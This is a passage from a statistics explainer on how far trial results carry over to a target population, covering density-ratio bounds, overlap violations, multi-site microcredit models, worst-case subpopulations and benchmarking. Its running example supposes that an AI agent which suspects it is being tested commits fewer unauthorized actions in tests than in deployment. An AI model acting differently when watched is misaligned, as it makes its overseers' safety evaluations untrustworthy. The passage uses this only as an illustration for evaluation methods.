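For the lowest average, step 3 starts from the lowest outcome. Sorting takes most of the computing time, and the whole calculation takes only milliseconds even for a trial with thousands of participants.

The algorithm can give wider bounds than the theory does because it imposes a weaker constraint. The model requires the ratio to average 1 at each value of the covariates, but the algorithm only makes the new weights add up to 1 over the whole arm. For the firm's arm without the safeguard at Λ = 2, failures start with a weight of 0.30 and successes with 0.70. Step 2 halves these to 0.15 and 0.35, which leaves 0.50 to assign. The algorithm adds 0.45 to failures, bringing them to 0.60, and the remaining 0.05 to successes. The upper limit is therefore 0.60, while the sharp limit in the table is 0.54.

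A failure rate of 60% would require long tasks to make up at least 0.66 of deployment, but they make up only 0.60. To reach that rate, the algorithm doubles the weight of long failures from 0.24 to 0.48, while long successes keep at least half of their 0.36. Nie and colleagues solve the same problem with covariate balance.

At Λ = 2, the arm-wide interval is [−0.53, 0.13], which is wider than the sharp interval of [−0.47, 0.13]. It is still valid, because every distribution that meets the stricter condition also meets the looser one. In the firm's case, the two intervals are the same for any Λ up to 1.5, so the tipping point is unaffected. For larger Λ, more data would not remove the difference, although according to the paper's consistency theorem the algorithm converges to the sharp bounds.

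With only a few groups, the analyst can run the algorithm within each group and average the results, weighting each group by its share of the target population. With many or continuous covariates, the analyst needs either a model of the whole outcome distribution at each covariate value x or a linear program with balance conditions.

### Width and coverage in simulations

Asiaee and colleagues test the method on the simulation in which the true effect is 2.25 but adjustment gives 2.00. With 500 trial participants, 1,000 target units and 1,000 repetitions, the results were:

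| Λ | Share of intervals containing the true effect | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.76 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 4.29 |

Worst-case bounds had a width of 14.6, more than five times the width of 2.76 at Λ = 2. An interval 2.76 wide centered on 2.00 runs from about 0.6 to 3.4, so it still shows a benefit, which the worst-case bounds cannot do. The factor of five is only a rough guide because it depends on an assumed outcome range of about 7.3, which was needed because the simulated outcomes have no maximum.

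The intervals are also somewhat wider than necessary. The paper reports a "sharpness ratio" of 0.98, but this compares the average width with the width from the same algorithm on a trial of 100,000, so it doesn't measure the effect of the missing condition within covariate values. Applying the threshold formula at each x in the simulation specified in the paper gives a width of about 2.4 at Λ = 2, while the algorithm gives 2.8 in the trial of 100,000.

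High coverage requires a large enough Λ, and the simulation does not show how to choose one. Strictly speaking, no finite Λ is large enough here, because the ratio of two shifted bell curves has no maximum. The paper gives a required value of 2.3 if the most extreme 1% of outcomes are ignored. Coverage was already 0.98 at 1.4, because the simulated shift moved the average much less than the worst case would have. A real shift could be closer to the worst case, and an interval based on the table's 1.4 would then be too narrow.

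The low coverage at Λ = 1.2 instead comes from sampling error, which the bounds do not account for. An interval 0.74 wide around 2.00 reaches 2.37, so with unlimited data it would contain the true effect, but it missed in almost a third of the repetitions.

Coverage at Λ = 2 was also complete in three other settings, with nonlinear effects, yes-or-no outcomes and occasional extreme outcomes. Asiaee and colleagues point out that yes-or-no outcomes gave the narrowest intervals, with an average width of 0.98. But an effect on such an outcome must lie between −1 and 1, so an interval of that width covers almost half of the possible range, compared with about a fifth of the worst-case range in the main simulation.

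All of this evidence comes from simulated data. The paper leaves applying the method to a real trial as a next step, so nobody has yet used it to show what values of Λ occur between actual trials and their target populations.

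## When the target is unlike the trials or not yet known

Weights and density-ratio caps both rely on trial units that resemble units in the target. But some targets include units unlike any in the trial, and some are in places whose prices and institutions differ from those of every trial site. Sometimes the analyst does not yet know who will use the result.

### Units missing from the trial

Suppose a new customer brings week-long tasks to the firm. These make up a quarter of deployment, and the rest is still 40% short and 60% long. Week-long tasks cannot get a weight because the trial had no week-long runs. Reweighting the short and long runs still gives −0.16, but that estimate now applies to only three quarters of deployment.

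Such gaps are easy to miss when they involve combinations of characteristics, because a trial can include many patients with each characteristic and none with all of them. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) gives an example from opioid addiction treatment, where overlap between trial and target fails for Hispanic women with a history of amphetamine and benzodiazepine use.

Measuring more covariates does not reveal the treatment's effect on kinds of people missing from the trial. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, discusses a program in northern Uganda that gave cash grants to young adults. Applicants had to write a proposal and pass a screening, so the trial contains nobody who lacked the initiative to apply. Even a perfect measure of initiative would not show what the grants would do for such people.

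Huang divides the target into units that the trial represents and a share p that it does not. The worst-case calculation is then Manski's for a trial that covers a known fraction of a population, with the transported estimate in place of the trial effect. If week-long tasks are the unrepresented share and make up 25% of deployment, the effect of the firm's safeguard across deployment is 0.75 × (−0.16) ± 0.25, or between −0.37 and 0.13. If they made up 10%, the range would be −0.244 to −0.044, and the firm could conclude that the safeguard helps on average without knowing its effect on week-long tasks. The range stays below zero as long as p is below 0.16 ÷ 1.16, or about 14%.

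*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) uses the same division for observational studies in which some kinds of people always or never get the treatment. Only one potential outcome is missing for those people, so the bounds are p wide instead of 2p. The firm can get the narrower width if it already runs week-long tasks without the safeguard. If 60% of them fail, the effect on these tasks is between −0.60 and 0.40, and the effect across deployment is between −0.27 and −0.02. The safeguard now helps on average even in the worst case, because it can cause new failures only among the 40% of week-long tasks that would succeed without it.

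Susmann and colleagues also let the analyst treat very rare kinds of unit as missing, along with those that are entirely absent. This widens the bounds but removes the noisiest part of the estimate, so the resulting interval can be shorter than an ordinary confidence interval.

Worst-case bounds don't use what the data show about similar units. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, instead limit how fast outcomes can change with the covariates. They raise the limit until the conclusion fails, then compare that limit with how fast outcomes change where there are data. Their method is for observational studies, but the idea also applies to trials.

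Suppose short tasks take one hour, long tasks eight and week-long tasks 40, and each arm's failure rate can change by at most L per extra hour. Each rate can then change by up to 32L between long and week-long tasks, so the effect on week-long tasks lies within −0.20 ± 64L. With a quarter of deployment missing from the trial, the average effect reaches zero if the effect on week-long tasks is +0.48, which requires an L of 1.1 percentage points per hour. The worst case also requires the two rates to move in opposite directions, whereas both rose in the trial. But a limit of 1.1 is hard to defend, because between one hour and eight the failure rate rose by 3.6 points per hour without the safeguard and by 2.1 with it.

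### The cash grants in Uganda

Huang also expresses the error from missing units through shares of variance. If effects vary equally among represented and missing units, the size of the error is

σ × √( R² ÷ (1 − R²) × p ÷ (1 − p) ),

where σ is the standard deviation of effects among the represented units and R² is the share of the variation in effects across the target that comes from the difference between the two groups. The *overlap robustness value* is the value that p and R² must both take to bring the effect to zero. It equals a ÷ (1 + a), where a is the size of the estimate divided by σ.

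For the firm, σ² is at most 0.44 − 0.16², or 0.414, and the overlap robustness value is 0.20. A missing fifth of deployment that explained a fifth of the variation in effects could be enough to bring the average effect to zero. This requirement is more demanding than it sounds, because with p at 20%, the effect on the missing tasks would have to be +0.64, meaning that the safeguard caused 64 more failures per hundred runs than it prevented.

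The Ugandan trial had 2,005 participants, and a household survey of 18,041 people represented the target. The grants raised vocational training by 337 hours in the trial, and the transported estimate is 207 hours (standard error 68). For earnings, the trial effect is 14,000 Ugandan shillings and the transported estimate is 7,220 (standard error 7,140). The overlap robustness values are 0.37 for training and 0.18 for earnings, and Huang concludes that the earnings result is more sensitive.

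The training result is more robust than 0.37 suggests. With 37% of the target missing, the average effect would be zero only if the grants reduced training by about 350 hours among the missing people. Huang's figures imply that people in the target train for only about 40 hours without a grant, so grants could not reduce their training by more than that on average. If the missing people also train this little without a grant, more than 80% of the target would have to be missing before the average effect could reach zero.

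The same check casts doubt on one of Huang's benchmarks. Huang estimates that a missing group resembling people with under nine years of education, who are 91% of the target, would produce an error of 547 hours, more than twice the estimated effect. An error that large would require the grants to cut training by almost 400 hours in that group. Analysts who use variance shares should convert them back into effects on the missing units, because impossible values are easy to see in that form.

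In Uganda, participants were between 14 and 59 years old, and 54% of the target is outside that range, so p is at least 0.54. Huang proposes fixing p at such a figure and calculating how much variation the missing group must explain. The printed formula has a factor in the numerator that belongs in the denominator. The corrected formula gives about 23% for training and 4% for earnings. The average effect on earnings would be zero if the missing people lost about 6,150 shillings each, which is at least possible.

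But only 8% of the survey population is 50 or older, so at least 46% must be under 14. Few policymakers would consider giving business grants to young children, so it would make more sense to exclude them from the target than to bound the effect on them. The firm could similarly report −0.16 for tasks of up to a day and say it has no estimate for longer ones.

Narrowing the target is less satisfactory when it excludes the units of interest. Statistical trimming can also leave a population that is hard to describe, because it drops units by their estimated probability of being in the trial. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) proposes a compromise: changing the target's distribution of only some covariates and leaving the rest as they are. The estimate still applies to a different population from the original target, so analysts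 should describe the new population when they report the result.

### Differences between whole sites

Huang's formula does not apply when p = 1, which happens if some feature of the setting differs from the trial for every unit in the target. For example, no borrower in a loan program with a 20% interest rate faces a rate of 60%. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) addresses this problem for treatments tested at several sites.

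They separate unit-level covariates, such as a borrower's age, from site-level variables, such as the interest rate, which are the same for everyone at a site. In each arm, the average outcome is an unrestricted function of the unit-level covariates plus a sum of site-level variables, each multiplied by a coefficient. The function and the coefficients are the same at every site, including the target.

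Comparing S sites gives at most S − 1 independent equations for these coefficients. If there are more coefficients than equations, many sets of coefficients fit the trials equally well and can imply different effects in the target. A larger sample at each site makes the site averages more precise, but only a trial at a site with a new combination of conditions can add an equation.

Boyarsky and colleagues illustrate this with two sites and two site-level variables, c₁ and c₂. The effect at a site is

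τ₀ + c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂.

A trial at site (0, 0), where both variables are zero, gives the base effect τ₀. A trial at (1, 1) gives τ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂, so the difference between the trials is θ₁ + θ₂. Suppose this sum is 1.2. The effect at a target at (2, 2) is then τ₀ + 2.4. The effect at (1, 0) is τ₀ + θ₁, but the trials do not determine θ₁ separately. θ₁ and θ₂ could both be 0.6, or θ₁ could be 50 and θ₂ −48.8.

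Now assume that neither coefficient exceeds 1 in absolute value. Since θ₂ is at most 1, θ₁ must be at least 0.2, so the effect at (1, 0) is between τ₀ + 0.2 and τ₀ + 1.

The target (2, 2) gets an exact answer even though it is further from the trials than (1, 0), because the model assumes that effects continue in a straight line from (0, 0) through (1, 1) and beyond. If effects level off after (1, 1), the exact answer is wrong, and the width of the interval at (1, 0) does not reflect that error.

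The firm would face the same problem if it had two test environments. Suppose the safeguard's effect is −0.16 where the agent has neither internet access nor memory of earlier runs, and −0.04 where it has both. In deployment, the agent has internet access but no memory of earlier runs. If the two features do not interact and each changes the effect by at most 0.10, the effect in deployment is between −0.14 and −0.06.

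### Restrictions on the coefficients

The cap of 1 is one of four kinds of restriction that Boyarsky and colleagues consider. Some of these restrictions distinguish *direct* terms, such as the interest rate, from *higher-order* terms, such as its square or its product with loan size.

- A *magnitude cap* limits the size of each coefficient. Its meaning depends on the units of the site-level variable, so the analyst has to fix these first.
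- *Effect hierarchy* requires every higher-order coefficient to be at most κ times as large as every direct coefficient in the same arm. At κ = 0 there are no higher-order effects, and at κ = 1 none can exceed the smallest direct effect.
- An *aggregate budget* compares sums instead. The higher-order coefficients in an arm can add up to at most κ times the total size of the direct ones, so one can be large if the others are small.
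- A *sign restriction* uses knowledge of direction, for example that a higher interest rate does not increase the benefit of access to credit.

Effect hierarchy can be a much stronger assumption than it sounds, because a single direct coefficient near zero forces every higher-order coefficient in that arm towards zero, including those for products that do not involve that coefficient's variable. The assumption also depends on where the analyst sets the zero point of each variable. In a model with squares and products, a direct coefficient is the slope at that zero point, so moving the point changes the coefficient.

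If no set of coefficients satisfies both the restrictions and the trial results, the *feasible set* is empty. In the two-site example, capping each coefficient at 0.5 would make it empty, because two such coefficients cannot add up to 1.2. An empty set means that a restriction or the model itself is false, unless the site averages are estimates, in which case sampling error can also be the cause. An unbounded interval means that the restrictions fail to bound some combination of coefficients that affects the target. Boyarsky and colleagues advise reporting an empty set or an unbounded interval as such instead of replacing it with a finite number.

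Software can return a single estimate when the data support only a range. In an analysis with unit-level covariates, the analyst regresses the site-level variables on them. Fitting a separate regression for each variable can introduce small errors that look like differences between sites, which make the equations seem to have a single solution. Boyarsky and colleagues prevent this by estimating the probabilities of all the sites together, which keeps the fitted values within the combinations that the sites cover.

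### Predicting microcredit effects in Bosnia and Morocco

Boyarsky and colleagues apply the method to seven experiments on microcredit (small loans to poor households), each in a different country. They treat one country as the target, use the other six experiments to predict how access to credit affects household revenues there, and compare the prediction with the result of that country's own experiment. They report results for Bosnia and Morocco, where the experimental estimates were 79.8 and 80.9 revenue units.

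The site-level variables are the type of promotion, the interest rate and the average loan size relative to income. Including their squares and products, there are nine coefficients per arm. Six sites give only five equations, so four combinations of coefficients are undetermined. Morocco is further than Bosnia from what the six sites cover. For Morocco, 89% (by length) of the difference between its conditions and the trial-site average lies in directions in which the trial sites do not vary, compared with 46% for Bosnia.

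The researchers first cap each coefficient at one standard deviation of revenue, then add a sign restriction on the interest rate and its products, and finally impose effect hierarchy with κ = 1.

| Restrictions | Width of interval, Bosnia | Width of interval, Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude cap | about 4,800 | about 9,300 |
| Cap and sign restriction | 4,390 | about 6,500 |
| Cap, sign restriction and effect hierarchy | 90 | about 6,400 |

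The final interval for Bosnia is [37.1, 127.3], which is entirely positive and contains the experimental estimate of 79.8. The final interval for Morocco is [−1,653, 4,763]. It also contains the experimental estimate, but it is wide enough to contain almost any plausible effect.

Several checks in the paper weaken the apparent success for Bosnia. After allowing for sampling error, the limits run from −1,070 to 1,407. The estimate also depends on how the analyst splits the data when fitting the regressions. Of the seven splits the researchers tried, four gave an empty feasible set and three gave positive intervals, with lower limits between 0.3 and 37.1. Removing any one of the six source countries made the interval for Bosnia include zero.

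Almost all of the narrowing comes from effect hierarchy. The interest rate has the smallest direct coefficient in both arms, so that coefficient limits every higher-order term, even the product of promotion and loan size. A milder version of the assumption compares each product only with the variables that make it up. With the magnitude cap alone, the milder version leaves the sign for Bosnia undetermined and narrows the interval by 4.3%, compared with 97.4% for the full version. The positive result for Bosnia therefore assumes that the interest rate's direct effect limits an interaction between two other variables. The paper gives no reason specific to microcredit for this assumption.

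The result is less sensitive to Bosnia's own loan terms. The interval stays positive when the researchers vary the interest rate across the whole range of the trial sites, and at 16 of the 21 loan sizes they tried. But none of these checks tests the model's assumptions, such as the assumption that the interest rate matters no more to people who already own a business than to others. Two countries are also too few to show how often such intervals contain the true effect.

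### When nobody has chosen the target

An analyst who does not know the target can ask how bad the average effect could be in any sizable part of the study population. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020) defines the *worst-case treatment effect* at level α as the least favorable average effect among all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the study population. At α = 100%, it is the average effect in the whole study population.

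The analyst estimates the effect at each value of the measured covariates, sorts the units from the least favorable effect to the most favorable, and averages over the first fraction α of them. This gives the least favorable average effect for any subpopulation of that size, so the analyst does not need to search through subpopulations.

The safeguard has its smallest effect on short tasks, which made up 80% of the firm's original trial. The worst 90% of runs therefore contain all the short tasks and half of the long ones, with an average effect of −0.111. For any α of 80% or less, the worst runs are all short tasks, and the average effect is −0.10. If only the mix of short and long tasks changes, the safeguard prevents at least ten failures per hundred runs in any target population.

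The average can be much more fragile when effects vary widely. Jeong and Namkoong consider effects that follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, where negative values are good. They report a worst-case effect of 0.184 at α = 90%, while their formula gives about 0.095, but both values reverse the sign of the average. Leaving out the 5% of people who benefit most already makes the average slightly positive.

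They apply the method to Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, using 2009 survey data on 82,993 people. The outcome is whether a person had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks. The study is observational, so they adjust for 396 covariates and assume that these capture every reason why enrollees differ from non-enrollees. Enrollment increased visits on average, but the worst-case effect was no longer statistically significant at α = 80%.

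Data from later years showed no significant average effect either. Groups with larger effects, such as Hispanic people and recent immigrants, had become a smaller part of the population, which is consistent with the warning based on the 2009 data. But a loss of significance does not show that an effect has disappeared, and the researchers describe their analysis of the changing population as heuristic.

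A second application gives a more robust result. In a survey experiment with 20,783 respondents between 1986 and 2010, researchers asked some people whether the country spends too much on "welfare" and asked others the same question about "assistance to the poor". The effect of the wording remained significant in every subpopulation that made up at least 20% of the sample.

Jeong and Namkoong suggest basing α on the size of the smallest group the analyst wants to protect, or reporting the α at which the conclusion fails. Because α depends on how common the group's members are in the study, the analyst can't set it from the group's size in the target alone. The firm's deployment has three times the trial's share of long tasks, so it counts as a subpopulation of the trial only if α is one third or less.

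The method covers many possible targets, but it assumes that outcomes at each value of the measured covariates are the same in all of them. It therefore does not account for unmeasured effect modifiers, changes in the treatment or differences between sites. It also does not cover units missing from the study, such as the firm's week-long tasks. In the invented example where the agent suspects it is being tested in most tests but few deployment runs, the effect in deployment is −0.06, which is worse than the supposed worst case of −0.10.

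Poor measurement also makes the result look better. If the firm had not recorded task length, every run would have the same estimated effect, and the worst case would be −0.12 at every α. That figure would be wrong even for a customer with only short tasks. Huang points out that a trial of similar people can likewise seem robust because it shows little variation in effects, even though it leaves more of the target unrepresented.

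The firm can allow for unmeasured differences by adding bounded variation. If these differences can shift the average outcome by at most λ in each arm at each task length, the worst effect over all mixes of short and long tasks is −0.10 + 2λ. The tipping point is then λ = 0.05, compared with 0.08 when the firm knows that 60% of its tasks will be long.

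## Choosing how large a difference to allow

All these methods need at least one number that the trial data cannot provide. Which number depends on the method, so it makes sense to choose a method for which the analyst can judge what values are plausible.

| What the analyst has | Method | What is left to choose |
|---|---|---|
| A suspected modifier, recorded in the trial but not in the target | Regression with an interaction (Nguyen and colleagues) | The modifier's average in the target |
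| A suspected modifier, recorded in neither | Strength times imbalance (Asiaee and colleagues) | Both factors |
| Weights, but no particular suspect | Error in the weights (Huang) | R² and ρ |
| Outcomes from trials at several sites | Limits on the influence of site conditions (Boyarsky and colleagues) | The limits |
| Outcomes without the treatment in the target | Bounded variation | λ for the treated arm only |

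More than one row of the table can apply. The firm, for example, has a suspected source of the difference, a set of weights and a failure rate from deployment. The failure rate is the best place to start, because it replaces an assumption with an observed value. With any method, the analyst still has to defend a value for the difference that remains.

### Benchmarking against measured covariates

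Analysts most often defend their choice by comparing it with variables they did measure. Hosman, Hansen and Holland (2010), in *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits*, called this benchmarking, "the use of data to establish reference points for speculation about omitted confounders". They studied critical-care patients who had not been randomized, so they worried about confounders instead of effect modifiers, but as in Huang's version, the analyst drops a measured covariate and sees how much changes. The practice is still spreading. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026), for example, adapts it to studies that compare changes over time in treated and untreated groups.

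Benchmarking restates an abstract parameter as a claim that people who know the subject can dispute. Many of them could say whether a missing variable might matter twice as much as age, though few have a view on whether an R² of 0.3 is large. Researchers usually try to record the variables they think matter most, which is some reason to expect the missing ones to be weaker.

However, the conclusion can depend on what the analyst compares. The firm's only benchmark is task length. Leaving task length out lowers the predicted failure rate from 30% to 20% without the safeguard and from 14% to 8% with it.

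| What the analyst limits | Change from omitting task length | Value at which the effect could be zero |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the effect | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Shift in each arm's failure rate (λ) | 0.10 without the safeguard, 0.06 with it | 0.08 in both arms |
| Ratio of outcome probabilities (Λ) | 1.5 without the safeguard, 1.75 with it | 1.46 |

The first row implies that a missing modifier would have to be four times as strong as task length to remove the effect, while the other two imply that one about as strong as task length could remove it. The results differ because longer tasks raise both failure rates, so most of the shift cancels out of the effect, whereas the worst case for λ and Λ moves the rates in opposite directions. If a missing modifier moved each rate by as much as task length does, but raised one and lowered the other, both rates would be 20%, leaving no effect.

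An analyst could therefore truthfully report either "four times as strong" or "equally strong". The first is fair only if the missing modifier would also shift outcomes in both arms together. But the agent's suspicion of being tested might affect outcomes only when the safeguard is on, and then none of its effect would cancel when the arms are compared.

For Λ, Asiaee and colleagues suggest a different benchmark that compares the outcome distributions of two groups within an arm, such as younger and older participants. They call it a heuristic because estimated density ratios are noisy, especially in the tails. In the firm's case the comparison gives 4, because long tasks with the safeguard fail four times as often as short ones. That figure is right only if the target consists entirely of one group and the trial entirely of the other.

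### Variables of another kind

A more basic objection is that a variable may be missing because it is unlike the measured ones. Motivation and suspicion are harder to record than age, sex and task length, but that has no bearing on how much they matter. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that benchmark values imply no particular bound on the actual confounder. To get one, the analyst would have to assume that the hidden variable is exchangeable with the measured ones (roughly, that it came from the same pool), which the paper calls a strong assumption. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) likewise warns that benchmarking cannot rule out confounding, and describes it as most useful when researchers already have good reason to believe that certain kinds of covariate matter.

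Choosing the right kind of benchmark is a partial remedy. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025), which applies its method to nursing in hospitals, lets researchers benchmark individual-level and cluster-level covariates separately. Task length is a property of the task, while suspicion depends largely on the environment, so the firm would learn more by running some tests on copies of real customer systems and others with dummy accounts, and comparing the safeguard's effect in the two.

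I would put it this way if the firm asked: benchmarking is better at exposing a fragile result than at certifying a robust one. 

A conclusion is open to doubt if a missing variable no stronger than a measured one would overturn it. Finding that the missing variable would have to be ten times as strong should reassure only readers who accept that it resembles the measured ones.

### How benchmarks go wrong

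Even for variables of the right kind, dropping one covariate at a time understates the importance of several similar ones (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2024, *Calibrated sensitivity models*). If the firm recorded both the duration of a task and its number of steps, dropping either would change little, because the other carries much of the same information. Dropping both together would show their combined contribution.

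In informal benchmarking, the analyst leaves out a covariate and treats it as if it were the hidden variable. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) gives a simple example of the problems with this approach. Formal versions, such as Huang's, correct for how leaving out a covariate changes the quantities the analyst is comparing.

Benchmarks also have sampling error, which analysts rarely report. The firm's benchmark of 0.04 depends on how much the safeguard's effect differs between short and long tasks. With only 200 long runs in each arm, the benchmark's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.08, so "four times as strong" could easily be "twice as strong".

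McClean and colleagues build the comparison into the model to deal with this. They assume

unmeasured confounding ≤ Γ × measured confounding,

and estimate the bounds and the measured part together, so that the confidence interval reflects uncertainty about both. (This Γ is a multiple of measured confounding, not the cap on a density ratio used by Nie and colleagues.) They find that accounting for this uncertainty can make a result look either more or less robust. They also admit that Γ is open to abuse, because an analyst can pick weak covariates as the benchmark and then report that only an enormous Γ would overturn the result.

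### Comparing outcomes without the treatment

Control outcomes from the target provide a direct test. The condition to check, derived by Ung and colleagues, is that average outcomes without the treatment are equal at every covariate value found in both settings. For the firm, the gap between the predicted 30% and the actual 25% implies that λ is at least 0.05 in that arm, though with sampling error the gap could be about 1 to 9 points.

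The firm should make the comparison separately for short and long tasks, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the average. If short tasks in deployment failed 22.5% of the time instead of 15%, and long ones 35% instead of 40%, the overall rate would still be the predicted 30%. The firm should also check that the test and deployment logs record failures the same way. If the deployment logs miss some unauthorized actions that the test logs catch, the 5-point gap may come from the logging rather than the agent's behavior.

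Even if the rates without the safeguard had matched at both task lengths, this would not show that the result with the safeguard carries over, because the transport assumption is a separate condition for each arm. Suppose suspicion matters only when the safeguard is on. With the invented figures used earlier, deployment runs without the safeguard would fail 30% of the time, as predicted, but runs with it would fail 24% of the time instead of 14%. The effect would then be −0.06 instead of −0.16. A match rules out modifiers that differ between the settings and change outcomes without the treatment, unless their influences cancel, but it cannot detect a modifier that changes outcomes only under treatment.

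A mismatch in control outcomes doesn't show that the effect fails to carry over, either. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (2022) considers a target in which everyone receives the control treatment, and assumes only that *relative* effects at each covariate value are the same in the trial and the target. If deployment lowers the failure rates without the safeguard by the same proportion at both task lengths, the rate with the safeguard is 11.7% under this assumption, and the effect is about −0.13. If absolute differences are assumed to be the same instead, the rate is 9% and the effect is −0.16. The control data fit both assumptions, so the firm has to choose the scale on other grounds.

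The gap in the control arm can still serve as a benchmark for the safeguard arm. The failure rate without the safeguard is known to be 25% in deployment, so the rate with the safeguard would have to be 11 points above the prediction to bring the effect to zero. That is more than twice the gap in the control arm, and in the opposite direction. The control-arm gap is a better benchmark than task length because it reflects all differences between testing and deployment, including those the firm did not measure. Its weakness is that it comes from runs without the safeguard.

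### Held-out sites and replications

With trials at several sites, the analyst can hold out the result from one site, predict it from the others and measure the prediction error. Repeating this for each site gives a set of errors from which to choose λ. Boyarsky and colleagues do something similar with the microcredit trials, though they use the held-out results to check their intervals instead of to set the limits. If there are only a few sites, the analyst has few errors on which to base the choice. Sampling error also inflates the errors.

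Replication projects provide many more. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), by Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, uses two from psychology, the Pipeline project and Many Labs 1, in which many laboratories ran the same experiments. Together they include 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Jin and colleagues generalize results from one site to another by adjusting for measured covariates, then examine the remaining difference.

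Confidence intervals that relied on the adjustment contained the target result too rarely. Jin and colleagues also cite earlier work by Lu and others in which covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. In medicine, the University of Michigan ISR project summary *A sensitivity analysis framework for generalizing randomized clinical trial results* similarly notes that observable differences do not fully explain why treatments perform differently in cancer trials and in ordinary care.

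But the measured differences did help to predict the *size* of the unexplained ones. When Jin and colleagues standardized both shifts (roughly, divided each by the spread of the quantity that shifted), the unexplained shift was usually no larger than the measured one. This pattern did not appear without standardization. Intervals that allowed an unexplained shift up to the size of the measured shift, in either direction, reached 95% coverage in most cases.

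This is the best evidence available for any rule about how large a difference to allow, because it comes from actual results rather than simulations. Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small random disturbances affect the whole population, so that measured and unmeasured variables shift by similar amounts. The model is plausible for laboratories that follow one protocol with whichever participants are available. It is less plausible when someone has deliberately changed one thing, and they caution that the pattern might not hold if recruitment changes.

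The firm's test environment differs from deployment by design, and the measured shift is large. The share of long tasks rises from 20% to 60%, which is one standard deviation. A rough version of the rule would let each arm's failure rate shift by one standard deviation of the outcomes among tasks of the same length, or about 0.39 without the safeguard and 0.26 with it. The effect could then be anywhere from −0.69 to 0.40. To get a useful interval from this rule, the firm would have to make its tests more like deployment. Holding out one of several test environments would not help much, because none of them is deployment.

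### Measured selection as a guide to the rest

Andrews and Oster (2019), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, also use measured differences as a guide, but they keep track of direction. In their model, both the treatment's effect on a person and that person's decision to join the trial depend on measured and unmeasured characteristics. If these characteristics have only a weak influence on who joins, then

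total bias ≈ Ψ × bias from measured characteristics,

where bias means the trial effect minus the target effect. The *selection ratio* Ψ is

1 + (covariance of the effect with the unmeasured drivers of participation) ÷ (covariance of the effect with the measured drivers).

If the unmeasured drivers of participation are unrelated to the effect, Ψ is 1 and the ordinary adjustment is enough. If they add as much bias as the measured ones and in the same direction, Ψ is 2. Andrews and Oster also show that when the same combination of characteristics drives both participation and the effect, Ψ is the share of variation in effects explained by all the characteristics, divided by the share explained by the measured ones. This ratio cannot be less than 1, so the ordinary adjustment then gives a lower limit on the bias.

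Andrews and Oster's example is an experiment on working from home at a Chinese call center, where about half the workers volunteered. The volunteers had longer commutes than the workforce as a whole (112 minutes against 97), and more of them had children (20% against 16%). Working from home raised job performance by 0.271 among volunteers, and adjusting for measured differences gives an estimate of 0.289 for all eligible workers. With Ψ between 1 and 2, the estimate ranges from 0.289 to 0.309. The effect would be zero only if Ψ were −14.7, and they conclude that the result is robust to a wide range of plausible assumptions.

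The tipping value of −14.7 is weaker evidence of robustness than its size suggests. It is the estimated effect divided by a correction of only about 0.018, and measured covariates that had little to do with the treatment's effect would also give a small correction and therefore a large tipping value. Andrews and Oster give a better argument for robustness, which is that commuting time and children are probably among the main reasons for wanting to work from home.

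The true value of Ψ can also fall outside the range from 1 to 2. In the firm's case, adjusting for task length moves the effect from −0.12 to −0.16, so the target effect is −0.12 − 0.04 × Ψ. Values of Ψ from 1 to 2 give effects from −0.20 to −0.16. But if suspicion reduces the effect in deployment to −0.06, Ψ is −1.5, because task length and suspicion bias the trial's result in opposite directions. The firm could not learn this from the trial. The condition that selection be weak also fails here, since the trial and target have very different mixes of tasks.

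### Reporting only the tipping point

An analyst who cannot defend any value may report only the tipping point. Asiaee and colleagues present this as an advantage of their tipping value of Λ, since the analyst need not commit to a particular Λ. Readers with different views can then compare the tipping point with the values they find plausible.

Reporting only a tipping point also leaves the hardest judgment to readers, who usually know less about the trial than the analyst does. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) says it is challenging to determine whether a robustness value is reasonable. McClean and colleagues observe that researchers often rely on a sense that a large value means a robust result. The same trial gives the firm tipping points of 0.08 for λ, 1.46 for Λ and 0.27 for Huang's robustness value, so a reader's sense of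 what counts as large is a weak guide.

The analyst can at least translate the number into outcomes. An engineer can assess a statement like "The safeguard would have no effect if deployment runs failed 22% of the time both with and without it." A tipping point for a zero effect may also be the wrong one for the decision, so Asiaee and colleagues recommend a second one for the smallest effect that matters in practice. If the firm needs the safeguard to prevent at least five failures per hundred runs, the tipping point for λ falls from 0.08 to 0.055.

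Expert judgment could guide the choice of how large a difference to allow, but methods for using it are underdeveloped. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) notes that the data cannot identify the bias function and recommends trying a range of functions. It leaves methods for choosing them with expert knowledge to future work.

### Catching a bad value

An allowed difference that is too small sometimes contradicts the data. For example, a λ of 0.03 for the firm's control arm implies a deployment failure rate of at least 27%, but the actual rate is 25%. With several sites, too small a difference may also leave the feasible set empty or cause held-out results to fall outside their intervals too often.

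Without such data, a cap on strength that is too low can go unnoticed, because the interval is narrow and the conclusion looks clear. In a simulation by Asiaee and colleagues, bounds based on strength times imbalance never contained the true effect when the cap was too low, and always did once it reached the true strength. When they added sampling error to the bounds, coverage was 100% even with the cap at zero, so a wide confidence interval can hide a cap that is too low.

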